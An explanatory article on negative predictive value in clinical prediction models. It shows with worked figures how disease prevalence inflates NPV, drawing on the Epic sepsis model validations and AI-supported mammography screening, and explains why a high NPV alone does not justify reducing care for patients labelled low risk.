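# Negative predictive value and the decision to reduce care for patients a clinical model labels low risk

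## What negative predictive value measures and how prevalence changes it

Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of patients labelled low risk by a test or model who do not have the condition, or do not develop it over a stated period. Doctors can use it to judge how far to trust a reassuring result. One minus NPV is the residual risk, the share of patients labelled low risk who do have or develop the condition.

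NPV predates machine learning and applies equally to a blood test or a questionnaire. It has become prominent in clinical machine learning because so many models sort patients by risk. Such a model turns data a hospital already holds, such as blood results, vital signs or a scan, into a score, and patients who score below a chosen threshold count as low risk. Papers on these models often report an NPV of 95% or 99% and then suggest that the low-risk patients could safely have less monitoring, testing or treatment than usual, known as de-escalation. Whether the NPV supports that suggestion depends on several things the NPV alone doesn't show, most importantly how common the condition was to begin with.

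### The two-by-two table

The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an extensive operation and a conservative one. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) ran the model on data from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. They classed a woman as high risk if her estimated probability of malignancy was 10% or more.

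| | Cancer | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Labelled low risk | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |

All four counts rest on a reference standard, the test or follow-up that decides whether a patient really had the condition.

The columns give sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. The other 5% are the missed share. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model labels low risk, 296 of 460, or 64%. The rows give the predictive values. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, 414 of 578, or 72%. NPV is 296 of 316, or 93.7%, which leaves a residual risk of 6.3%.

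The same 20 women therefore make up 4.6% of the women with cancer and 6.3% of the low-risk group. The two percentages are close here only because nearly half the women had cancer. When a condition is rare, they can differ widely, and a model can miss a large share of the cases even though almost no one in its low-risk group has the condition.

### The formula, and what prevalence does to it

Suppose a share p of all the patients assessed have the condition. This is the prevalence or, for a future event such as a cardiac arrest, the incidence over the stated period. The model misses some of these patients, and the misses make up (1 − sensitivity) × p of everyone assessed. Of the remaining 1 − p, the model correctly clears a share equal to its specificity, so the true negatives make up specificity × (1 − p). Everyone labelled low risk belongs to one of those two groups, and NPV is the true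 negatives' part of the total:

NPV = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

*Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994), a short note for doctors, gives this formula and warns that predictive values from one study do not apply everywhere. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity shows why.

| Prevalence | No-skill NPV | Model's NPV | Residual risk | Residual risk ÷ prevalence |
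|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 95% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.26 |
| 20% | 80% | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |

Every row shows the same model, which misses one in five patients who have the condition. The NPV differs only because the patients differ, yet an NPV of 99.7% makes the model sound excellent and an NPV of 80% makes it sound poor.

The no-skill NPV is the NPV of low-risk labels assigned at random. A random group has, on average, the same prevalence as the whole population, so its NPV is one minus the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, random labels have an NPV of 99%, and a model can improve on that by at most one percentage point.

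Dividing the residual risk by the prevalence gives a fairer measure. A result of 1 means the label added nothing, while 0.25 means a patient labelled low risk has a quarter of the average patient's risk. Dividing the share of cases the model missed by the share of all patients it labelled low risk gives the same number, which is useful when a paper reports those two figures. At 20% prevalence, the model labels 68% of patients low risk and that group contains 20% of the cases, so the result is 20 divided by 68, or 0.29.

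Even a poor model can have a high NPV when the disease is rare. If the sensitivity drops to 50% and the specificity stays at 80%, the NPV at 1% prevalence is still 99.4%. Medical students learn the mnemonic SNOUT, which means that a negative result on a sensitive test rules a disease out. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* objects that an insensitive test can also have an acceptable NPV at low prevalence, so an acceptable NPV is not evidence that the test was sensitive.

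In Altman and Bland's own example, high prevalence instead makes the NPV low. Among patients who had a liver scan, 75% had abnormal livers, and 54 of the 81 with a normal scan had normal livers, an NPV of 67% (the note prints 0.59, apparently an error). In a clinic where 25% of patients have abnormal livers, the same scan would have an NPV of 95%, so a reader who saw only the first result might reject a useful scan.

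The formula can also be written using odds, which separates the test's accuracy from the prevalence among the patients. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a prevalence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

odds of the condition after a low-risk label = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − sensitivity) / specificity]

The second bracket is the negative likelihood ratio, the factor by which a low-risk label multiplies the odds of having the condition. For the 80% model it is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. At 20% prevalence, the label lowers the odds from 1:4 to 1:16, which is a risk of 1 in 17, the 5.9% in the table. The review *Medical Diagnostic Tests* counts a ratio below 0.1 as convincing evidence against a disease.

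The odds form can also be used to calculate the negative likelihood ratio a test needs to reach a target NPV. An NPV of 99% means that the odds of having the condition after a negative result are 1 to 99. At 20% prevalence, reaching that target requires a ratio of about 0.04, which few tests achieve. At 5% prevalence, a ratio of 0.19 is enough. At 1% prevalence, the required ratio is 1, so even a coin flip, which gives no information about the patient, would meet the target.

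These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* states the underlying assumption that nothing affects the test result except whether the patient has the disease. This assumption does not hold in real clinics. Where a condition is rarer, the cases may also be milder, and mild cases are easier to miss. An NPV calculated for a new hospital is therefore a first estimate that still needs to be checked on that hospital's patients.

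### Why papers report NPV beside AUROC

Most papers on clinical models lead with another number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

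AUROC summarises ranking well, but it is a poor guide to any single decision because it sets no threshold for low risk and depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91. Every woman would then fall below the 10% threshold, including those almost certain to have cancer, and the threshold would indicate the conservative operation for all of them. They add that no AUROC value marks the point at which a model becomes useful.

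A clinician thinking of skipping a test needs to know how much risk remains for a patient labeled low risk. NPV addresses this directly because it is calculated among patients with that label. Sensitivity is calculated among patients known to have the disease, and the clinician does not yet know whether this patient has it. The *Cochrane Handbook* for reviews of diagnostic tests, which *Test accuracy of drug and antibody assays for predicting response* cites on this point, also suggests that readers understand predictive values more easily than sensitivity and specificity. Studies therefore usually report both AUROC, which measures how well the model tells patients apart, and NPV, which measures how often a low-risk label is correct.

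Van Calster and colleagues are less supportive of NPV. They accept it only as a descriptive measure, reported with positive predictive value and in addition to a core set: AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the condition, and a measure such as net benefit, which weighs false positives and false negatives by the harm they do. The list is unchanged in the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They object to NPV because a model with wrong probabilities can have a higher NPV than the correct model. For example, if a model overestimates everyone's risk, only the patients at lowest risk stay below the threshold, so the NPV goes up.

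Calibration is the agreement between the risks a model predicts and the rates researchers observe. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about 10% of them have the condition. ADNEX underestimated the risk for the 894 women, who had 23% more cancers than its probabilities added up to. Van Calster and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to correct this. The order of the women stayed the same, as did the AUROC to three decimal places, so the model was no better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones. But more women now had a predicted risk above 10%, so the low-risk group shrank from 316 women to about 200, the NPV rose from 93.7% to 96.5%, and specificity fell from 64% to 42%.

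Calibration also matters because NPV is an average over everyone below the threshold. After the rescaling, the low-risk women had a residual risk of 3.5% as a group. That group included a woman with a predicted risk of 9%, and 9% is the better guide for her. An individual's predicted risk can depend on which model the hospital uses. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports that, in suspected deep vein thrombosis (a clot usually in the leg), models with similar overall performance gave the same individuals very different risks.

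### Choosing a threshold to reach a target NPV

Moving the threshold on any score trades false negatives against false positives. The AUDIT, a ten-question screen for alcohol problems, runs from 0 to 40, and a score of 8 usually suggests hazardous drinking. Stewart and Connors (2004), in *Screening for Alcohol Problems*, note that lowering the cutoff to 4 would catch more people with a drinking problem but also flag more people without one.

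To reach a target NPV, developers start with patients whose outcomes they know. They rank these patients by score and, for each threshold they try, count the patients below it and the cases among them. They then choose the highest threshold that keeps the risk among patients below it acceptable, because it labels the most patients low risk. They should confirm the result on new patients, because a threshold chosen to perform well on one dataset usually performs slightly worse on the next. Lowering the threshold normally raises the NPV but shrinks the low-risk group. A model that labels only three patients in a thousand low risk, all of them healthy, has an NPV of 100% but little practical use, so an NPV should be reported with the share of patients labelled low risk.

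*Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Tool* (Plante, Blau and colleagues, 2020) gives a numerical example of this trade-off. Its model used 15 routine blood measurements to identify emergency patients who probably did not have COVID-19. PCR tests, the reference standard, were scarce at the time, and one commercial laboratory had reported a seven-day lag. The model had an AUROC of 0.91 when tested on 1,020 confirmed cases and 171,734 patients from before the pandemic, who could not have had COVID-19. When the comparison group was instead patients from 2020 with negative PCR tests, the AUROC was 0.89.

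Cases made up 0.6% of that mixture, which does not reflect the prevalence in any real emergency department, so the researchers calculated the NPV at three assumed prevalences. The share of patients labelled low risk is in brackets.

| Threshold (score out of 100) | Missed share | Negative likelihood ratio | NPV at 1% prevalence | NPV at 10% | NPV at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 0.099 | 99.9% (41%) | 98.9% (38%) | 97.6% (34%) |
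| 2 | 7.4% | 0.124 | 99.9% (59%) | 98.6% (55%) | 97.0% (50%) |
| 5 | 14.5% | 0.185 | 99.8% (78%) | 98.0% (72%) | 95.6% (66%) |
| 10 | 20.6% | 0.235 | 99.8% (87%) | 97.4% (81%) | 94.4% (74%) |

At 20% prevalence, 1,000 emergency patients include 200 with COVID-19. A threshold of 1 labels 342 patients low risk, including 8 who have COVID-19. A threshold of 10 labels 742 low risk, including 41 who have it. These policies are very different, but their NPVs differ by only about three points. At 1% prevalence, the NPVs are nearly the same. The threshold of 10 still misses about a fifth of the cases, yet its NPV is 99.8%, and labeling patients at random would give 99%.

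Plante and colleagues imagine a hospital that will accept an NPV of 97.5%. If 20% of its patients have COVID-19 it must set the threshold at 1, and the model spares about a third of them a PCR test. If 10% have it, the researchers would raise the threshold to 10 and spare 81%. (Their own table gives 97.4% there, a hair under the target, so a strict hospital would stop at 5 and spare 72%.)

In this example, a hospital that chose a threshold of 10 in a quiet month, when prevalence was 10%, would be accepting a residual risk of 2.6%. If prevalence then doubled, the residual risk would rise to 5.6%, but the software would be unchanged and would give no warning. The paper does not discuss this consequence, which means that someone has to keep monitoring prevalence.

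### A "consistently high NPV" for bleeding in the skull

A recent meta-analysis uses a high NPV to justify less urgent care. In *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pooled 45 studies of software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Commercial systems had a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1%. The researchers used the pooled figures to calculate predictive values at a range of prevalences. They describe a "consistently high NPV", at least 92.3% in their results section and over 94% in their discussion, as strong evidence for using AI to rule out bleeding. They write that the NPV exceeds 98% in a typical emergency department and that radiologists can confidently move AI-negative scans down the queue.

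At 15% prevalence, the formula gives an NPV of 98.2% for the commercial systems, compared with 85% for random labels. A scan that the software clears has about an eighth of the average scan's risk.

The same sensitivity also means that one bleed in ten goes into the slow queue. Alhasan and colleagues give the example of a department that scans 50 heads a day at 15% prevalence. It would see seven or eight bleeds a day and send about three of them to the slow queue every four days. A radiologist still reads those scans eventually, so the harm depends on how long the reading is delayed. NPV doesn't measure that delay, and Alhasan and colleagues stress that each hour of it is associated with more death and disability.

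The weakness is clearer for individual types of bleed. Epidural bleeding, between the skull and the brain's outer lining, often needs urgent surgery. It is also the type the software detects worst: the research algorithms in the analysis caught 75% of cases, with a specificity of 96%. But epidural bleeds are only about 2 to 5% of all bleeds, so in a department with 15% prevalence they appear on roughly one scan in 200. Because they are so rare, the NPV for epidural bleeding is still 99.9%. Alhasan and colleagues say that current systems cannot serve as standalone rule-out tools for epidural bleeding or for subarachnoid bleeding, which spreads over the surface of the brain. They based that conclusion on the sensitivities, and the NPV would not have supported it.

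### How many patients stand behind the figure

To support its calculated values, the meta-analysis also reports an observed NPV of 96.8%, based on an average of 62 AI-negative patients, 60 without bleeding and two with it. If 62 patients were the whole sample, the 95% confidence interval for the residual risk would run from about 0.4% to 11%. Most doctors would accept a 0.4% risk, but an 11% risk means missing a bleed in about one in nine patients cleared.

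Small samples mislead most when they contain no misses, because an NPV of 100% looks like certainty. If the true residual risk is r, the chance that n low-risk patients in a row include no miss is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives r ≈ 3/n, which is the upper 95% limit on the residual risk when there are no misses among n patients. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

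No misses among 100 patients is compatible with a residual risk of 3%. To show that the risk is below 0.5%, a study needs 600 low-risk patients with no misses. Only patients labelled low risk count towards n, so a study of 1,000 patients that labels a fifth of them low risk has an n of 200 and, with no misses, an upper limit of 1.5%. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, and their smaller numbers raise the limit. If 40 of those 200 patients are over 80, the limit for them is 7.5%.

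When prevalence is low, a model may miss no cases among the patients it labels low risk simply by chance. A random sample of 100 patients from a population in which 1% have the condition will contain no cases 37% of the time. Researchers who want to defend a threshold therefore need to plan in advance for enough low-risk patients. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) provides calculations for models that classify patients at a threshold.

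The rule of three accounts only for chance. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises two further questions about any study that reports zero events: how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, and how long they followed the patients. Both questions apply to NPV, because a patient who goes home without the definitive test and falls ill elsewhere a week later counts as a true negative unless the researchers learn of the illness. A patient who stayed well under full usual care may also have done so because of that care.

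## Sepsis alerts: an NPV of 97 to 99 percent with two in five cases missed

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an infection. According to the international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Many hospitals therefore use software to look for early signs of sepsis.

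The Epic Sepsis Model is made by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health record software to many US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the model combines data from a patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, blood results, vital signs and drugs given, into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider sepsis. Version 1, released in 2018, was a regression formula, which adds up weighted inputs. Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can also retrain version 2 on their own patients.

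Both versions are alarms, so a patient who scores below the threshold gets usual care. The researchers who validated the model did not propose giving such patients less. But both versions have NPVs as high as those used to argue for de-escalation in papers on other conditions, so the model is a good test of whether such a figure could justify reducing care.

### Four health systems with the same sensitivity

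Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a sign that staff suspected infection (a body fluid culture together with antibiotics) and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ dysfunction. By that standard, 7,401 encounters (3.3%) involved sepsis.

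To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold at the score that caught 60% of that site's sepsis cases. That score ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a patient scoring 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but count as low risk at Emory. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and NPV from 0.97 to 0.99. Because the paper rounds NPVs to whole percentages, the residual risks below are calculated with the NPV formula from each site's incidence, sensitivity and specificity.

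| Site | Sepsis incidence | No-skill NPV | Specificity | Reported NPV | Residual risk | Residual risk ÷ incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 95.9% | 83% | 98% | 2.0% | 0.49 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 93.6% | 88% | 97% | 3.0% | 0.47 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 96.5% | 94% | 99% | 1.5% | 0.43 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 98.2% | 96% | 99% | 0.8% | 0.42 |

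The model missed 40% of cases at every site. Random labels at MetroHealth would have had an NPV of 98.2%, higher than the model's NPV in Oregon.

Because sensitivity is the same at every site, only incidence and specificity can make the NPVs differ. Oregon's residual risk is four times MetroHealth's, and nearly all of that gap comes from incidence. With MetroHealth's specificity, Oregon's residual risk would fall only from 3.0% to 2.8%, but with MetroHealth's incidence instead, it would fall to 0.8%. Specificity matters more between sites with similar incidence. The odds of sepsis after a low-risk label are about a third higher at Michigan than at Emory, and incidence contributes a factor of 1.18 and specificity a factor of 1.13.

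Specificity has a limited effect on the negative likelihood ratio when the model misses so many cases. With 40% missed, the ratio is 0.48 at Michigan and 0.42 at MetroHealth, and it would be 0.40 even if the model never raised a false alarm. At this miss rate, a negative result cannot reduce the odds of sepsis by more than 60%, however high the NPV.

Of 10,000 Oregon encounters, 640 involve sepsis. The model flags 384 of these, along with about 1,120 encounters without sepsis. It labels the remaining roughly 8,490 low risk, but 256 of those involve sepsis. Across all four sites, the model misses 40% of encounters with sepsis, or roughly 2,960.

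### A higher NPV where the model catches fewer cases

The same pattern appears within a single health system. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, with the scores hidden from staff. They used a threshold of 25 for all patients. Overall sensitivity was 62% and NPV was 98.5%, but both varied with age.

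| Age | Sepsis incidence | Sensitivity | NPV | Residual risk ÷ incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99.5% | 0.66 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 98.8% | 0.46 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 96.5% | 0.50 |

The NPV is highest in the youngest group, where the model missed 35 of 54 cases. A hospital that reduced monitoring wherever the NPV exceeded 99% would start with the patients whose sepsis the alert is least likely to catch. Few young patients score above 25, whether or not they have sepsis, so a threshold that works tolerably for older patients is too high for them. Poor ranking does not explain the missed cases, since the AUROC was 0.87 in the youngest group and 0.75 in the oldest.

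Version 1 is a more extreme example. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 encounters that began in two Houston emergency departments. No alert appeared in 138,702 of them, including 3,180 with sepsis, which gives an NPV of 97.7%. Sensitivity was 41.5% when an alert at any point in the encounter counted as catching the case, and 14.7% when sepsis had to follow within six hours of the alert. The NPV was the same under both definitions because the group without an alert was the same. A simulated random alert had an NPV of 98%, and Ostermayer and colleagues attribute the model's NPV mostly to the rarity of sepsis.

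A 2021 University of Michigan study first drew wide attention to version 1's weaknesses. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the study's main results: 2,552 cases of sepsis in roughly 38,500 hospitalisations, an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and an NPV of 95%. The NPV is correct, since the formula gives 94.6% at a sepsis rate of 6.6%, but random labels would give 93.4%. Patients the model labelled low risk still had 82% of the average risk of sepsis.

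Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the chosen threshold was relatively low and suited a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, as Epic said, but it could not reduce missed cases.

Nor would an NPV from Michigan have told other hospitals much about their own. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the studies of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Sepsis incidence ranged from 4.0% to 12.1% across the hospitals, so the no-skill NPV alone ranged from 96.0% down to 87.9%. (Their negative likelihood ratios are upside down, with specificity divided by the missed share. The Michigan study therefore appears with a ratio of 1.24, when the usual definition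 gives 0.81.)

### One label for a whole stay, or one for each score

These NPVs are calculated per encounter, and an encounter counts as low risk only if the score never crossed the threshold. Staff cannot know that until the encounter is over. A nurse deciding at 2 p.m. whether to skip the 6 p.m. checks has only the scores so far.

Researchers can instead evaluate each prediction by checking whether sepsis followed within a fixed period. When Wong and colleagues did this with a four-hour period, the sensitivity at Michigan fell from 60% to 25%, with a specificity of 96%. Their figures imply that sepsis followed only about 0.2% of predictions within four hours. That gives an NPV of about 99.8%, less than a tenth of a percentage point higher than random labels would give. The NPV rose even though the model caught a smaller share of cases, because far fewer patients develop sepsis in any four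 hours than over a whole stay. Patients with low scores still had nearly 80% of the average risk for those four hours.

Tuttle and colleagues compared the two methods. For the prediction-level analysis, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight, and repeated this every hour. The AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.86 in the encounter-level analysis. They argue that encounter-level analysis overstates the model's performance because it uses information that nobody has at the time. For patients who develop sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also had short stays, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which left little time for a false alarm.

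The drop was smaller in the four-system study, where the AUROC for four-hour predictions was 0.75 to 0.86. Those sites had tuned the model to their own patients, while the Boston hospitals used the generic version, so the size of the drop probably depends partly on tuning. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-level results depend on the time windows researchers choose.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours so that staff have fewer to check. Wong and colleagues recommend this because staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis within four hours. In the Boston data, however, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Muting after a false alarm early in a stay can suppress the alert that would have come just before sepsis began. In a hospital that mutes alerts, the absence of an alert is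 therefore weaker evidence that a patient is safe than a low score is.

### Which patients count as having sepsis

Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | Incidence | No-skill NPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 2.9% | 97.1% | 0.89 |
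| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0.94 |

Switching the definition of sepsis from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 raises the NPV of random labels by 1.7 points. At least 3,466 encounters count as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1, and any of these that the model labelled low risk would change from misses to true negatives. The 2021 dispute was also partly about definitions. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

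Sepsis-3 also poses a problem for anyone considering less care because it depends partly on what staff do. A patient with sepsis who never received a culture and antibiotics counts as a true negative. If a hospital ordered fewer cultures for low-risk patients, it would record fewer cases among them, and the measured NPV could rise while more sepsis went untreated. Alerts, which were live at all four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that made flagged patients count as cases. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels.

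The four-system study also left out some of the earliest cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. The share of sepsis encounters removed ranged from 9.8% at Emory to 30.1% at Michigan. Of every 100 sepsis encounters at Michigan, 30 had no usable score, and the model flagged 42 of the other 70. Counting those 30 as misses would reduce the sensitivity to 42% and raise the residual risk from 2.0% to 4.2%.

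The exclusion is reasonable if the hospital waits for a usable score before labeling any patient low risk. A hospital that treated "no alert yet" as reassurance would have an NPV closer to 96% than 98%.

### What a hospital could do with the label

The model's low-risk label is still informative. Encounters with that label have about half the overall risk of sepsis, 3.0% compared with 6.4% in Oregon and 0.8% compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth. A flagged encounter in Oregon has a 26% chance of sepsis, almost nine times the risk of an unflagged one, so a hospital with few staff to spare could reasonably send them to flagged patients first.

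Trial evidence also supports using alerts to add care. Prescott and colleagues cite SCREEN, a randomised trial with 60,055 patients, in which electronic alerts combined with staff education and feedback were associated with 15% lower in-hospital mortality over 90 days. The trial tested them together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the alerts.

When the model is used only as an alarm, the 256 patients per 10,000 it missed in Oregon still have the nurses, blood tests and routine checks that might reveal their sepsis. If the hospital cut those checks for everyone the model labels low risk, these patients would lose some of that protection.

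The Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2026 *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* state that clinicians should not rule out sepsis with a single biomarker or diagnostic test. They also recommend several other screening scores over qSOFA, a short bedside score that NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* describes as less sensitive. For adults who are unlikely to have an infection and are not in shock, the guidelines suggest holding off on antimicrobial drugs while continuing to monitor them closely. Monitoring lets staff correct a wrong judgement, so a low-risk label from this model would be a poor reason to stop it. The label could more plausibly contribute to a decision to wait before starting antibiotics.

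A hospital that wanted to use the model to rule out sepsis would also need a lower threshold. At the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at Mass General Brigham, the positive predictive value was 20%. Those figures imply that the model would label 91% of encounters low risk and miss about 118 cases per 10,000. Lowering the threshold to 9 raised the sensitivity to 82%, reduced the share labelled low risk to 79%, and cut the misses to about 52 per 10,000. Staff would have to evaluate about nine flagged encounters to find one case, up from five. The lower threshold prevents more than half of the misses, but the NPV rises only from 98.7% to 99.3%.

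## Breast screening: fewer human readings for low-risk mammograms

About 6 in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening are found to have cancer, which makes it rarer than sepsis was at any of the hospitals above. But the evidence for reducing care is stronger here, because Swedish researchers have run a large randomised trial in which low-risk women's mammograms received fewer human readings.

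European screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, usually every two or three years. Two radiologists normally read each one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in Germany, where the two work independently. If either finds the images suspicious, they discuss them with a head radiologist and recall the woman for further tests if the suspicion remains. The second reader catches some cancers that the first overlooks, but Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software, estimates that about 97% of mammograms are normal. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

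AI software can score each mammogram for signs of cancer. When the score is low, a screening programme can save work by having one radiologist read the image instead of two, or by reporting the image as normal without a human reading. A single reader may still find a cancer in the low-risk group that day, but if nobody reads the image, the cancer goes undetected until the woman notices symptoms or returns for her next screen.

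### NPV when fewer than 1% of women have cancer

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women, 6 of whom have cancer, and labels half the mammograms low risk. If the programme chooses that half at random, it will contain 3 cancers on average, for an NPV of 497 out of 500, or 99.4%. A good tool might put only a tenth of the cancers in the low-risk half, or 0.6 on average, for an NPV of about 99.9%.

| Missed share | Cancers labelled low risk, per 1,000 women screened | NPV | Residual risk ÷ prevalence |
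|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random labels) | 3.0 | 99.40% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 99.70% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 99.88% | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 99.98% | 0.04 |

The negative predictive values of a useless tool and a good one differ by half a percentage point. Rounded to whole percentages, the value would be 99% for random labels and 100% for a tool that left a quarter of the cancers in the low-risk half.

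The other columns are easier to act on. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, random labels would put 300 cancers in the low-risk half, the good tool 60 and the best tool in the table 12. Inviting younger women, who have fewer cancers, raises NPV but does not by itself improve the missed share.

An early retrospective study, covered in AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, shows how little NPV helps in choosing a threshold. If radiologists had not read the 70% of mammograms with the lowest scores, they would have missed 0.3% of the cancers that screening found. If they had not read the lowest 80%, they would have missed 2.6%. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, going from 70% to 80% raises the number missed from about 2 to about 16 per 100,000 women but lowers the NPV only from 99.997% to 99.98%.

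### The MASAI trial: one reader instead of two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested the one-reader approach, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also produced marks showing suspicious areas, and the radiologists turned these on after reading the images without them.

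| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

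Removing a second reader cannot by itself find more cancers, so the gain must have come from the other help the software gave. Radiologists could see each score as they read, and Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make them more suspicious of high-scoring images and less inclined to recall women with low-scoring ones. The one human reader of a low-risk mammogram therefore knew that the software had found little, and was not an independent check on it. MASAI tested fewer readings, visible scores and marked images together, so its results may not hold for a programme that adopts only fewer readings.

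### Why interval cancers test a low-risk label

When radiologists recall a woman, further tests soon show whether it was a false alarm. Women they clear don't get a biopsy, so a missed cancer may come to light later as an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between a clear screen and the next scheduled screen.

Testing the low-risk label requires counting interval cancers as well as cancers detected at screening. If both the software and the radiologists miss a cancer, it is absent from the count of detected cancers, and its mammogram looks like a correct low-risk result. Software also tends to miss the same cancers that radiologists do. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of a commercial model gave its top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of interval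 cancers.

The missed share for scores of 1 to 9 from that model is 6.5% when only screen-detected cancers are counted. It would be about 19% with the mix of cancers in the MASAI control group, which had about 5 screen-detected cancers and 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The Norwegian study also compared an older version of the model, which had given a top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version looked clearly better on screen-detected cancers but was no better on interval cancers.

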